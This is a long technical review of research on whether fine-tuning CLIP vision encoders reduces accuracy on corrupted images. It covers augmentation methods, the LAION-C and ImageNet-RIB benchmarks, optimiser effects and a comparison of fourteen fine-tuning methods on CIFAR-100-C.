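In the worked example, with a single template, FLYP's image-to-caption half is a form of cross-entropy. The main difference from cross-entropy with a text-based head is that it compares only the classes in the batch, about 400 of ImageNet's 1,000. The caption-to-image half has no counterpart in ordinary fine-tuning. The ablations replaced both halves together, so they cannot show which one helps.

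Smaller batches left ImageNet accuracy about the same but slightly lowered accuracy under shift, which is weak evidence that the number of classes or images compared at once matters. Training with only the image-to-caption half of the loss, at the same batch size and learning rate, would show whether FLYP's advantage depends on also matching each caption against multiple images.

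## The case for treating corruptions as a separate problem

Weight averaging, limits on how much the encoder changes, head-first training and contrastive fine-tuning are all meant to preserve what the encoder learned in pretraining. This may be the wrong goal for corrupted images, because the original encoder performs poorly on severely corrupted images and a method that kept its features intact would keep most of that weakness. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that zero-shot CLIP averaged 25.7% accuracy on ImageNet-C, with 55.0% for brightness changes but only 13.0% for Gaussian noise. Maharana and colleagues found that ViT-B/16 scored 37.9% under severe Gaussian noise even on CIFAR-10, which has just ten easy classes.

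On this view, the way to make a model robust to corruption is to train it on varied or corrupted images until its features stop responding to the corruption. Bao and colleagues found that CLIP's encoder represents the corruption along with the object, which fits this view because those features would need to change.

The argument is weaker for mild damage, where the original encoder still has a lot of accuracy to preserve. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, applied nine everyday alterations to ImageNet images. Zero-shot ViT-L/14 scored 68.4% on the unaltered images and lost between 1.1 points with contrast changes and 9.4 points with glass blur.

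### Methods for synthetic shifts seldom help with natural ones

The main evidence that synthetic and natural shifts are separate problems comes from Taori and colleagues. Of the 204 models they tested, 86 used adversarial training, special augmentation or a modified architecture to gain robustness. Several of these did much better on synthetic shifts than expected from their ordinary accuracy, but most gained little or nothing on natural ones. Only training on larger and more diverse data helped on several natural shifts, and it did not always work.

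Some corruptions predicted natural robustness better than others. Models that were robust to brightness changes or Gaussian blur also tended to do better on re-collected test sets such as ImageNetV2. But models trained on images with those two alterations had no substantial effective robustness on these test sets, so the correlation doesn't mean that one kind of robustness produces the other.

ImageNet-R was an exception. A model trained with two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, scored 11.2 points above the line for ordinary models. This may be because paintings and sculptures differ from photographs partly in texture and colour, which augmentation also changes.

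None of this shows the converse, that methods for natural shifts fail on corruptions. To show that, researchers would have to fine-tune the same encoder with and without such a method, then compare accuracy on corrupted images while allowing for any difference in reference accuracy. The models that Taori and colleagues collected could not provide this evidence. Among the more accurate ones, the best was only about two points above the line on re-collected test sets, which is too little natural robustness to measure its effect on corruptions. Zero-shot CLIP has far more natural robustness, so fine-tuning could reduce it by much more.

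### How augmentation works

Augmentation alters an image each time it is used in training but keeps its label the same, so the model can lower its loss only by predicting that label for many versions of the image. This makes the model less likely to rely on features that the alterations change.

*RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) reduced the method to two settings, the number of operations $N$ and their shared strength $M$. For each image, RandAugment picks $N$ operations at random from a list of 14, including rotation, contrast and brightness, and applies them in turn at strength $M$. With $N=2$ there are $14^2 = 196$ possible sequences. Cubuk and colleagues chose the settings for accuracy on ordinary images, where RandAugment raised a ResNet-50 from 76.3% to 77.6% on ImageNet.

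Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, aimed at corruptions instead. Long sequences of operations can make an image unrecognisable, so AugMix blends several short ones:

1. **Make three altered copies** of the image $x$, each with a chain of one to three random operations.
2. **Average the copies** with random weights $w_i$ that add up to 1.
3. **Blend the result with the original**, using a random share $m$:

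$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x)$$

AugMix does this twice for each image and adds a penalty if the model's predictions for the original and the two blends, $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$, disagree:

$$\ell(p_0, y) + \lambda\cdot\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=0}^{2}\text{KL}(p_j\,\Vert\,\bar p), \qquad \bar p = \frac{p_0+p_1+p_2}{3}$$

The penalty is zero when all three predictions match. With two classes, if the model gives "dog" a probability of 90% for the original image and one blend but 30% for the other blend, the penalty is $0.19\lambda$.

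On CIFAR-10-C, random chains of operations cut a network's error from 26.9% to 17.0%. Blending the chains lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the penalty brought it down to 11.2%. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, AugMix reduced the mean corruption error from 80.6 to 68.4. Error on clean images fell by only 1.5 percentage points, so better general recognition is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

These networks started from random weights, and results for CLIP can be harder to interpret. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 on 100 ImageNet classes with a method that alters training images according to which regions drive the model's predictions. Accuracy was 4.0 points higher than with conventional training under Gaussian noise and 2.1 points higher under blur, but it was also 3.2 points higher on clean images, so there is little sign of a benefit specific to corruption.

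AugReg, short for augmentation and regularisation, is a recipe for training vision transformers. In *How to train your ViT?*, Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) combined RandAugment with the image-blending method MixUp and two methods that randomly switch off parts of the network. In pretraining on ImageNet, well-chosen settings helped about as much as ten times the data. The recipe didn't help when they fine-tuned pretrained models, but they measured accuracy only on ordinary test images, so it might still help a fine-tuned model with corrupted ones.

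Strong augmentation may also cost CLIP some accuracy under natural shifts, as Wortsman and colleagues found.

### Overlap between augmentation and ImageNet-C

Augmentation can compromise ImageNet-C as a test of unfamiliar damage, because some of its operations also appear among the corruptions or produce similar images:

| Operation | In RandAugment | In AugMix | Related ImageNet-C corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
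| Brightness | Yes | No | Brightness |
| Contrast | Yes | No | Contrast |
| Sharpness | Yes | No | Blur, at low settings |
| Solarise (inverts bright pixels) | Yes | Yes | Impulse noise |
| Sideways shift | Yes | Yes | Motion blur, when shifted copies overlap |

AugReg includes RandAugment, so models trained with it were trained on at least two of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, which makes their ImageNet-C scores harder to interpret. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the operations that obviously overlap with ImageNet-C from AugMix, along with all noise and blur. But AugMix can still average an image with shifted copies of itself, which smears edges much as movement does, and motion blur was among the corruptions on which AugMix helped most.

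Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured this kind of similarity. They described each alteration $t$ by the average change it makes to a network's features, $f(t)$. The distance between a set of augmentations $A$ and a corruption $c$ is then that of the closest augmentation:

$$d(A,c) = \min_{a\in A}\,\big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}[f(c)]\big\rVert$$

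They used the closest one because a network can learn from rare examples. When they trained on a mix of images with impulse noise and images with motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until hardly any of the training images had impulse noise.

Mintun and colleagues trained networks with 512 combinations of nine basic augmentation operations and tested them on CIFAR-10-C. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between error and the distance from the augmentations to the corruption was above 0.6. Removing operations with the same name as a test corruption is therefore not enough to make that corruption new to the model.

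### Fine-tuning CLIP on compressed images

Liu and colleagues applied the idea directly to CLIP. They fine-tuned ViT-L/14 on 20,000 ImageNet training images, without labels, using JPEG compression at quality settings from 30 to 70. Their loss has two terms, where $f$ is the original encoder, $f'$ the fine-tuned one, $P(x,k)$ the image compressed at quality $k$, and $n$ the number of images:

$$L_1 = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \cos\big(f'(x),\,f'(P(x,k))\big), \qquad L_2 = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \cos\big(f(x),\,f'(x)\big)$$

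Training minimises $L_1 + \lambda L_2$. The robustness term $L_1$ pulls the vectors of an image and its compressed copy together, and the utility term $L_2$ keeps the vectors of clean images where they were.

Liu and colleagues measured robustness as the radius of the smallest ball that contains an image's vectors at several compression levels. A radius of 0 means that compression does not change the vector.

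| Model | Radius under JPEG compression | Zero-shot accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.084 | 68.4% |
| λ = 0 | 0.01 | 0.2% |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.05 | 66.6% |
| λ = 1 | 0.06 | 68.0% |
| λ = 5 | 0.07 | 68.3% |

With $\lambda = 0$ the encoder became useless, because an encoder that gives every image the same vector minimises $L_1$, and only the utility term prevents this. The utility term is a form of feature preservation. For vectors of length 1, $\lVert a-b\rVert^2 = 2-2\cos(a,b)$, so the term is equivalent to the distance penalty that Morelli and colleagues used against natural shifts. The method thus depends on preserving pretrained features as well as on training with damaged images.

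The practical benefit is probably small. The original model scored 65.1% on compressed images, 3.3 points below its accuracy on clean ones. Liu and colleagues did not report accuracy on compressed images after fine-tuning, but they found that accuracy losses were generally larger when the radius was larger. If the loss shrank in proportion to the radius, $\lambda = 1$ would recover about one of the 3.3 points while lowering accuracy on clean images by 0.4 points.

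They also didn't test the fine-tuned model on the other eight alterations, so it is unknown whether the gain carried over. Mintun and colleagues' results suggest that it would carry over mainly to damage that looks like compression.

### LAION-C and the doubts about ImageNet-C

Li and colleagues argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests web-trained models on unfamiliar damage, because such damage is already common online. The 58 vision models they tested averaged close to 60% or more on ImageNet-C, and scores levelled off on a simplified 16-class version.

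LAION-C replaces the usual corruptions with six artificial distortions that rarely occur even on the web. Each comes at five intensities, and the task is to sort images into 16 broad classes such as "dog" and "boat". The best of 19 human participants averaged 55.2%, while the best model scored 67.5%.

To check that the distorted images still contained enough information to classify, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP-style model, ViT-H/14, on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions. The table gives its average accuracy over the five intensities.

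| Distortion | Effect on the image | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as short line segments | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and misaligns the colours | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |
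| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with 150 to 1,000 shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | Pastes on 100 to 1,200 patches from other images | 24.6% | 67.4% |

(The paper's breakdown by intensity disagrees with these averages for geometric shapes and stickers.)

Accuracy on the strongest vertical-line distortion rose from 19.4% to 90.0%, while accuracy on undistorted images fell by only 0.6 points. Training on distorted images can therefore give large gains that preserving the original features could not. But the model had trained on every distortion in the test, and Li and colleagues suspect that it learned cues that people would not use. They advise against training on LAION-C except for analysis, because the dataset can't test how a model handles unfamiliar distortions once the model has trained on it. Fine-tuning on five of the distortions and testing on the sixth would show whether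 any of the gain carries over to a distortion the model hasn't seen.

Whether ImageNet-C has become too easy depends on the model and the severity. Many of the web-trained models in Li and colleagues' comparison had been further trained on ImageNet, and their scores are averages over all severities. Zero-shot CLIP scores 25.7%, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Li and colleagues also treat difficulty as a sign of novelty, but familiar damage can also be hard if it destroys enough of the image.

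### Does training on known damage help with unknown damage?

The strongest objection to augmentation is that a model may learn to handle only the specific corruptions it was trained on. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained ResNet-50 networks from random weights on distorted images in 16 broad classes. The networks were more accurate than people on the distortion they had trained on, but often did no better on others. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, was close to chance on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to people.

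Training on more types of image did not make networks robust to new types of noise. Two networks learned eight types of image well, but each scored only about 11% to 14% on a kind of noise left out of its training. Guessing would score 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored over 70%. A CLIP-style encoder might generalise better, since it starts with features learned from a much wider range of images.

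Later augmentation methods generalized better, though unevenly. Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark from ten corruptions chosen to look different from those in ImageNet-C, and set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 performed about equally well on both.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new corruptions | Reduction on ImageNet-C | Reduction on the new corruptions |
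|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the image, lost nearly all its benefit on the new corruptions. AugMix kept more than half, probably because its blends are more varied, so almost any new corruption resembles some of them.

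LAION-C provides similar evidence for vision transformers. Li and colleagues tested two ViT-B models with almost the same ImageNet accuracy. The one pretrained on labelled images with AugReg averaged 47.1% on LAION-C, and the one pretrained on web images and captions averaged 36.4%. The AugReg model used patches half as wide, which may account for part of the gap. Still, broad augmentation seems to help even with distortions it does not include.

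Broad pretraining can also protect against unfamiliar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues tested five models that did not rely mainly on augmentation, and each model's error was at most 1.1 points higher on the new corruptions than on ImageNet-C. One of them, a ResNeXt pretrained on Instagram photos, had lower error on both benchmarks than any of the augmented ResNet-50s, although it was also a larger network.

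Fine-tuning on the wrong kind of altered image can make CLIP much less robust to corruptions. FARE and Sim-CLIP are versions of CLIP's image encoder fine-tuned on adversarial images, whose pixels have tiny changes designed to mislead a model. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) compared them with the original encoder in a captioning system. Their performance dropped by more than 50% on corruptions such as snow, blur, noise and fog, and the original CLIP did best on every corruption. The paper attributes the drop to the loss of CLIP's general abilities during adversarial fine-tuning. If that is right, preserving pretrained features matters for corrupted images too, and augmentation should work best when combined with it. Later work has attempted this by using LP-FT with harder training images.

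## Does fine-tuning lower accuracy on corrupted images?

The answer depends on the fine-tuning data, the optimiser and the measure of robustness. Fine-tuning on ImageNet raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by at least 20 points for two CLIP-style encoders, while fine-tuning a third on photographs of cars reduced it almost to zero.

To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, researchers have to test the same encoder on corrupted images before and after.

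### How ImageNet-RIB works

Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) tested encoders before and after fine-tuning in *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*. RIB stands for Robustness Inheritance Benchmark. The benchmark uses eight datasets: the five usual natural shifts, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing. The last two contain ImageNet's validation photographs converted into cartoons and drawings.

The procedure is to fine-tune a model on one of the eight datasets, test it on the other seven, and repeat this with each dataset in turn. If $A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}$ is the original model's accuracy on dataset $j$, and $A_i^{(j)}$ its accuracy there after fine-tuning on dataset $i$, the robustness improvement is

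$$RI_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\left(A_i^{(j)} - A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}\right)$$

with $n = 8$. The mean robustness improvement (mRI) is the average of the eight $RI_i$ values, and a negative mRI means that fine-tuning lowered accuracy overall.

ImageNet-C makes up only an eighth of this score, so the average can rise even when accuracy on corrupted images falls. In one example from the paper, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet without captions was fine-tuned on the paintings and other renditions in ImageNet-R. Its accuracy rose from 28% to 47% on ImageNet-Sketch and from 39% to 51% on ImageNet-Drawing, but fell from 56% to 52% on ImageNet-C. The average over all seven test sets rose by about four points.

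Most of the benchmark's "pretrained" models had already been fine-tuned on ImageNet, so the main results for CLIP-style encoders measure the effect of a further round of fine-tuning. Hwang and colleagues also tested zero-shot versions of the same encoders, and comparing these with the ImageNet-tuned versions shows the effect of the first round.

### Fine-tuning on ImageNet

For ViT-B/16, accuracy rose on corrupted images and fell on paintings and other renditions:

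| Pretraining data | Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned on ImageNet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's image-text pairs | ImageNet-C | 38.2% | 62.6% | +24.4 points |
| OpenAI's image-text pairs | ImageNet-R | 73.5% | 65.9% | −7.6 points |
| LAION-2B | ImageNet-C | 43.0% | 63.0% | +20.0 points |
| LAION-2B | ImageNet-R | 80.6% | 68.8% | −11.8 points |

(LAION-2B is a public collection of about two billion web images with captions.)

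The difference probably arises because ImageNet-C consists of ImageNet photographs with corruptions added. If fine-tuning teaches a model how ImageNet's photographers framed their subjects, or which of two similar dog breeds a label refers to, that knowledge still helps when the photograph is blurred but helps less with a painting.

Fine-tuning also raised the share of clean-image accuracy that was kept on corrupted images, even though clean-image accuracy itself rose. The OpenAI model's accuracy on clean ImageNet images rose from 64.4% to 85.3%, and the share it kept on corrupted images rose from 59% to 73%.

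After fine-tuning, however, the CLIP-style encoders were no more robust to corruption than classifiers pretrained on labels. The table compares them with three ViT-B/16 models that never used captions, two of them trained with the AugReg augmentation recipe:

| Pretraining before ImageNet | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | Retention on ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with AugReg | 79.2% | 56.0% | 71% | 38.0% |
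| ImageNet-21k | 81.8% | 58.3% | 71% | 47.3% |
| ImageNet-21k, with AugReg | 84.5% | 66.5% | 79% | 56.8% |
| OpenAI's image-text pairs | 85.3% | 62.6% | 73% | 65.9% |
| LAION-2B | 85.5% | 63.0% | 74% | 68.8% |

The fine-tuned OpenAI model beat the stronger AugReg model on all five natural shifts, including by 9.1 points on ImageNet-R and 11.6 on ObjectNet, but scored 3.9 points lower on ImageNet-C. So its pretraining still gave it an advantage on new styles and settings, but not on noise and blur.

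### Did effective robustness fall?

A proper estimate of effective robustness requires a line fitted to many ordinary models, but one model is enough for a rough estimate. The odds that the AugReg model trained only on ImageNet answers correctly are 3.81 to 1 on clean images and 1.27 to 1 on ImageNet-C, about a third as high. If corruption reduces every ordinary model's odds to the same fraction, a model with 64.4% accuracy on ImageNet should score 37.7% on ImageNet-C, and one with 85.3% should score 66.0%.

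The table shows the same calculation for the OpenAI encoder with two other models as the standard. The ResNet-50 calculation uses the ImageNet-C error that Mintun and colleagues reported and assumes the usual ImageNet accuracy of 76%.

| Model used as the standard | Effective robustness, zero-shot | Effective robustness, fine-tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet with AugReg | +0.5 points | −3.4 points | −3.9 points |
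| ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k | +2.2 points | −1.7 points | −3.9 points |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | +9.0 points | +5.7 points | −3.3 points |

The small fall depends on the assumption about odds, and a line with a shallower slope could turn it into a small rise. Either way, the change is small compared with the 24-point gain in accuracy, so most of that gain would be expected from a model that has become better at recognising ImageNet's classes.

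The estimates also suggest that zero-shot CLIP had much less robustness to lose on corrupted images than under natural shifts. Averaged over the five natural shifts, the larger ViT-L/14@336px started 37.6 points above the line for ordinary models and lost 16.6 of those points when Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned it. On ImageNet-C, ViT-B/16 started at most about nine points above the standard, and barely above it when the standard was a model trained with strong augmentation.

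These results complicate the idea that fine-tuning makes CLIP vulnerable to blur and noise by making it rely more on texture. Cross-entropy fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered shape bias in the encoders Tu and colleagues tested. If the ImageNet-RIB encoders changed in the same way, any resulting loss of accuracy on corrupted images was much smaller than the gain from better recognition.

### Augmentation, prompts and the new classifier

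The two versions of each encoder differed in more than fine-tuning. Hwang and colleagues took the fine-tuned models from timm, a public library of image models, and name them without giving their training recipes. Those recipes probably differed from the plain fine-tuning used in most studies of natural shifts. The fine-tuned OpenAI ViT-B/16 in timm scores 85.3% on ImageNet, while Wortsman and colleagues reached 81.3% with the same encoder. *CLIP Itself is a Strong Fine-tuner* (2022) reached 85.7% by adjusting the training settings, and concluded that earlier work had substantially underestimated how well CLIP can be fine-tuned.

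If the recipe for the public models included strong augmentation, they may have trained on some of the alterations used in ImageNet-C. Of the two models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the one trained with AugReg scored 8.2 points higher on ImageNet-C but only 2.7 points higher on ImageNet. An effect of that size would account for about a third of the OpenAI model's gain.

Weak prompts may also have lowered the zero-shot scores. Hwang and colleagues measured 64.4% accuracy on ImageNet, while Maharana and colleagues measured 67.7% with the same encoder. Better class descriptions would probably raise accuracy on ImageNet-C too, but by much less than 24 points. In *Uniformity First* (2025), adding descriptions of the corruption to the prompts of a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION data did not recover the lost accuracy. The paper concludes that CLIP's features do not represent image quality well enough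 for such prompts to work.

The choice of severity matters more than the prompt when combining figures from different papers. The 38.2% in ImageNet-RIB is high enough to suggest that it is an average over all five severities. Maharana and colleagues found an average of 24.5% at severity 5. Subtracting that from the fine-tuned model's 62.6% would give a gain of 38 points, but much of it would come from the change in test images.

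The new classifier is harder to rule out as an explanation. When Wortsman and colleagues trained only the classifier of ViT-L/14@336px, ImageNet accuracy rose by 8.6 points, compared with 9.6 when they trained the whole network. A new classifier might also produce much of the gain on ImageNet-C without any change to the encoder's features. Training a linear probe without augmentation on the same frozen ViT-B/16, then testing it on ImageNet-C, would show how much of the gain comes from the classifier.

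These explanations don't change the finding that fine-tuning did not lower accuracy on corrupted images, but they make it unsafe to conclude that fine-tuning made the encoder insensitive to corruption.

### Fine-tuning on cars

The opposite result came from Stanford Cars, a set of photographs labelled by make, model and year. It has 196 classes and about 8,000 training images. Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of ViT-B/32 on it and then tested them on ImageNet-C:

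| Pretraining data | Before | After | Share of earlier accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 35.9% | 2.6% | 7% |
| LAION-100M | 27.3% | 20.8% | 76% |

The encoder with the smaller pretraining set started 8.6 points behind and finished 18.2 points ahead.

Part of the collapse may be unrelated to corruption. An encoder fine-tuned on cars needs a separate classifier for ImageNet's classes, and that classifier did not adapt as the encoder's features changed. If fine-tuning changed the features for images of dogs, the classifier may fail on clean photographs of dogs as well as blurred ones. The 2.6% accuracy therefore shows that the model is useless for classifying ImageNet-C images, but not that it has become especially sensitive to corruption.

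Fine-tuning on data much closer to ImageNet also led to large losses. The LAION-2B model that had reached 63.0% on ImageNet-C fell to between 8.5% and 32.6% after further fine-tuning in ImageNet-RIB. Its accuracy on clean ImageNet images also dropped, to roughly 40% or lower in the worst runs, so here too the model had lost much of its general ability to recognise objects. The AugReg model trained only on ImageNet stayed at around 70% or above on clean images.

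### Dataset size and pretraining scale

Hwang and colleagues conclude that when the fine-tuning dataset is small, models pretrained on larger and more varied data can become less robust than models with less pretraining. This would explain why a strong encoder can improve after fine-tuning on ImageNet but deteriorate after fine-tuning on one of the benchmark's smaller sets. ImageNet has 1.28 million images covering all 1,000 classes that ImageNet-C tests, while a set of a few thousand images provides far less evidence about which features the model should keep.

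Comparing ImageNet with Stanford Cars cannot isolate the effect of dataset size, because the subject matter also differs. Fine-tuning on ImageNet trains the encoder on the classes that appear in the test, almost none of which are in Stanford Cars. Even a million car photographs might do little to help the encoder keep recognizing blurred dogs.

Hwang and colleagues also measured each fine-tuning dataset's distance from ImageNet, using the optimal transport dataset distance. This is the least total movement needed to turn one labelled dataset into the other, measured here in the features of a ViT-B/16. Accuracy on clean ImageNet images tended to fall more when the dataset was further from ImageNet, with a correlation stronger than −0.5 for ordinary fine-tuning. But distance did not consistently predict accuracy on the shifted test sets, so it is not a reliable predictor of accuracy on corrupted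 images.

The effect of pretraining scale is also uncertain. OpenAI's collection and LAION-100M differ in both size and how their creators chose the images, and encoders trained on different data may respond differently to the same learning rate. ImageNet-RIB uses one standard recipe for all its models, so an encoder could do badly because that recipe does not suit it, even if it would remain robust with gentler training.

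### The optimiser explains much of the loss

The standard ImageNet-RIB recipe trains for ten epochs with a batch size of 64, using SGD with momentum and a learning rate of 0.005. On a small dataset such as ImageNetV2, which has 10,000 images, this takes about 1,560 weight updates, compared with roughly 25,000 when Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. Training for too long is therefore unlikely to have caused the accuracy losses, but the individual updates may have been too large.

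Hwang and colleagues tested this by switching to AdamW with a learning rate of 0.00001. For the zero-shot OpenAI ViT-B/16, the average drop across the benchmark shrank from 31.2 points to 0.9. This result is the main argument against treating ImageNet-RIB as proof that fine-tuning inevitably damages CLIP.

The two optimisers turn gradients into weight changes differently. With gradient $g_t$ and learning rate $\eta$, SGD with a momentum of 0.9 updates each weight by

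$$m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,m_t$$

AdamW divides a running average of the gradient, $\hat m_t$, by the square root of a running average of its square, $\hat v_t$. Leaving out weight decay, its update is

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient stays at a constant positive value $g$, the SGD step grows to $\eta g/(1-0.9)$, or $0.05g$ at the benchmark's learning rate. The AdamW step is about $\eta$ whatever the size of the gradient:

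| Constant gradient | SGD step | AdamW step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.00001 |
| 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 |

The SGD step is 500 times as big as the AdamW step for a weight with a large gradient, and half as big for a weight with a very small one. Over 1,560 updates, AdamW could move a weight by at most about 0.016, but SGD could exceed that in four steps once its momentum had built up.

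CLIP's gradients vary widely between layers, and Kumar, Shen and colleagues traced SGD's loss of accuracy under natural shifts to large changes in the first layer. The same problem could occur in ImageNet-RIB. It might matter even more for corrupted images, because the first layer processes the raw pixels and any change to it affects every later layer.

The AdamW experiment changed both the update rule and the learning rate, so it does not show which of them mattered. Small steps can also preserve a model because it learns very little from them. A learning rate of 0.00001 is within the range that Wortsman and colleagues used for ViT-B/16, but they made far more updates. A fair comparison of the optimisers would also require similar accuracy on the fine-tuning task.

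An average loss of 0.9 points across eight equally weighted test sets could still include a 7.2-point drop on ImageNet-C, if the other seven scores stayed the same. The Stanford Cars collapse involved a different encoder and different data, so changing the optimiser might not prevent it as effectively.

### Test photographs that appear in training

Some ImageNet-RIB results overstate accuracy on corrupted images because the model was fine-tuned on other versions of the same photographs. ImageNet-C, ImageNet-Cartoon and ImageNet-Drawing are all made from ImageNet's validation images. A model fine-tuned on ImageNet-Drawing has therefore trained on a version of each ImageNet-C photograph, with its correct label. It may classify a blurred copy correctly because it has memorised the label that goes with that composition.

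This affects the ImageNet-C results for two of the seven other fine-tuning sets in the benchmark, as well as a separate experiment in which Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned on the validation images themselves. A rise in ImageNet-C accuracy after such training could come from memorization, better recognition or greater robustness. A fall would be more informative because it would have happened despite the advantage.

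The leak does not affect the public models fine-tuned on ImageNet, as long as the fine-tuning used only ImageNet's training images. It therefore does not explain why their ImageNet-C accuracy rose by 20 points or more. Because of the leak, Hwang and colleagues left out the three affected datasets when they compared dataset distance with accuracy on ImageNet.

### Corruptions that depend on depth

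ImageNet-C's corruptions don't account for depth, so its defocus blur is equally strong on a dog in the foreground and a fence far behind it. A real lens blurs objects according to their distance, and the 3DCC benchmark imitates this using the scene's depth. Its corruptions include near focus, which keeps close objects sharp and blurs distant ones, and a version of motion blur. Like ImageNet-C, it alters ImageNet's validation images at five severities.

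Tu and colleagues included 3DCC in their evaluation of 84 zero-shot CLIP models and 44 versions fine-tuned on ImageNet. They found that architecture strongly affected robustness to these corruptions. Convolutional encoders were more stable than vision transformers, and ViTamin, a newer encoder design, was also comparatively robust. Vision transformers did better when their pretraining data had been filtered more carefully.

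These differences make it risky to judge fine-tuning by comparing the averages of different groups of models. If the fine-tuned group contained more convolutional encoders, it could look more robust even if fine-tuning had no effect. The ImageNet-RIB results for CLIP also may not apply to convolutional encoders, since the ImageNet and Stanford Cars comparisons used only vision transformers. A convolutional CLIP might lose less accuracy on corrupted images, or have less to gain from fine-tuning.

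## Do the remedies for natural shifts also help on corruptions?

Some do, but a remedy's results under natural shifts are a poor guide to its results on corruptions. In the broadest test on a CLIP-style encoder, methods that average models were the most accurate on corrupted images. Most methods that limit how far fine-tuning moves the model did worse than plain fine-tuning on these images, although they did much better on sketches and paintings. Limiting movement helped a great deal only where plain fine-tuning had severely damaged the model.

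### Fourteen ways to fine-tune CLIP on small images

Aminbeidokhti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and tested it on CIFAR-100-C at severity 5 only. CIFAR-100-C applies the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to CIFAR-100's test images. They trained each method for 20 epochs with AdamW and chose its learning rate and stopping point by accuracy on clean validation images.

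The comparison includes three methods related to LoRA. DoRA splits each weight matrix into a size and a direction and applies the low-rank correction mainly to the direction. PACE adds noise to the adapters' features and trains the model to give consistent outputs, and SoMA trains only the minor components of each weight matrix. The comparison also includes AdamSPD, an optimiser that pulls selected weights back towards their original values, and CLIPOOD, which combines a modified loss with averaging over the course of training.

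| Method | Clean | Corrupted | Corrupted, compared with plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model soup (five models) | 91.1% | 63.0% | +5.4 points |
| GMixout | 90.9% | 62.1% | +4.5 points |
| Moving average of the weights | 89.9% | 58.7% | +1.1 points |
| Plain fine-tuning | 89.7% | 57.6% | – |
| AdamSPD | 88.2% | 56.5% | −1.1 points |
| Random tenth of the weights | 90.2% | 56.1% | −1.5 points |
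| Mixout | 88.7% | 55.7% | −1.9 points |
| SoMA | 87.8% | 55.2% | −2.4 points |
| LoRA | 89.9% | 55.0% | −2.6 points |
| PACE | 87.4% | 54.7% | −2.9 points |
| DoRA | 88.2% | 54.4% | −3.2 points |
| CLIPOOD | 86.7% | 53.2% | −4.4 points |
| LP-FT | 74.6% | 43.0% | −14.6 points |
| Linear probe | 74.1% | 42.9% | −14.7 points |
| Zero-shot | 64.3% | 33.3% | −24.3 points |

Every form of training improved accuracy on corrupted images over the zero-shot model. A linear probe, which trains a new classifier on the frozen encoder, raised it by 9.6 points. That is about two fifths of the gain from plain fine-tuning, and the rest required changes to the encoder.

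Only three methods did better than plain fine-tuning, and all of them average weights from separate training runs or different stages of one run. The model soup did best but took five training runs, while GMixout came within a point of it with one. The moving average's 1.1-point lead over plain fine-tuning may be due to chance, since Aminbeidokhti and colleagues repeated runs with different random seeds only on other datasets. Averaging does not guarantee a gain, since CLIPOOD also averages weights during training and did worse than plain fine-tuning.

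LoRA and training a random tenth of the weights both scored slightly higher than plain fine-tuning on clean images but lower on corrupted ones, so weaker learning of the task cannot explain their lower scores on corrupted images. The original encoder's response to noise and blur may be part of the problem, and restricting how the encoder changes may preserve that response. This is a guess, because the experiment did not examine the encoder's features.

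LP-FT's result is weak evidence about how well the method works. Its scores are almost identical to the linear probe's, so the second stage of training can hardly have changed the model. Kumar and colleagues found that LP-FT was slightly more accurate than plain fine-tuning on ordinary test images, but here it was 15 points less accurate. The learning rate may have been too low, or the chosen stopping point too early.

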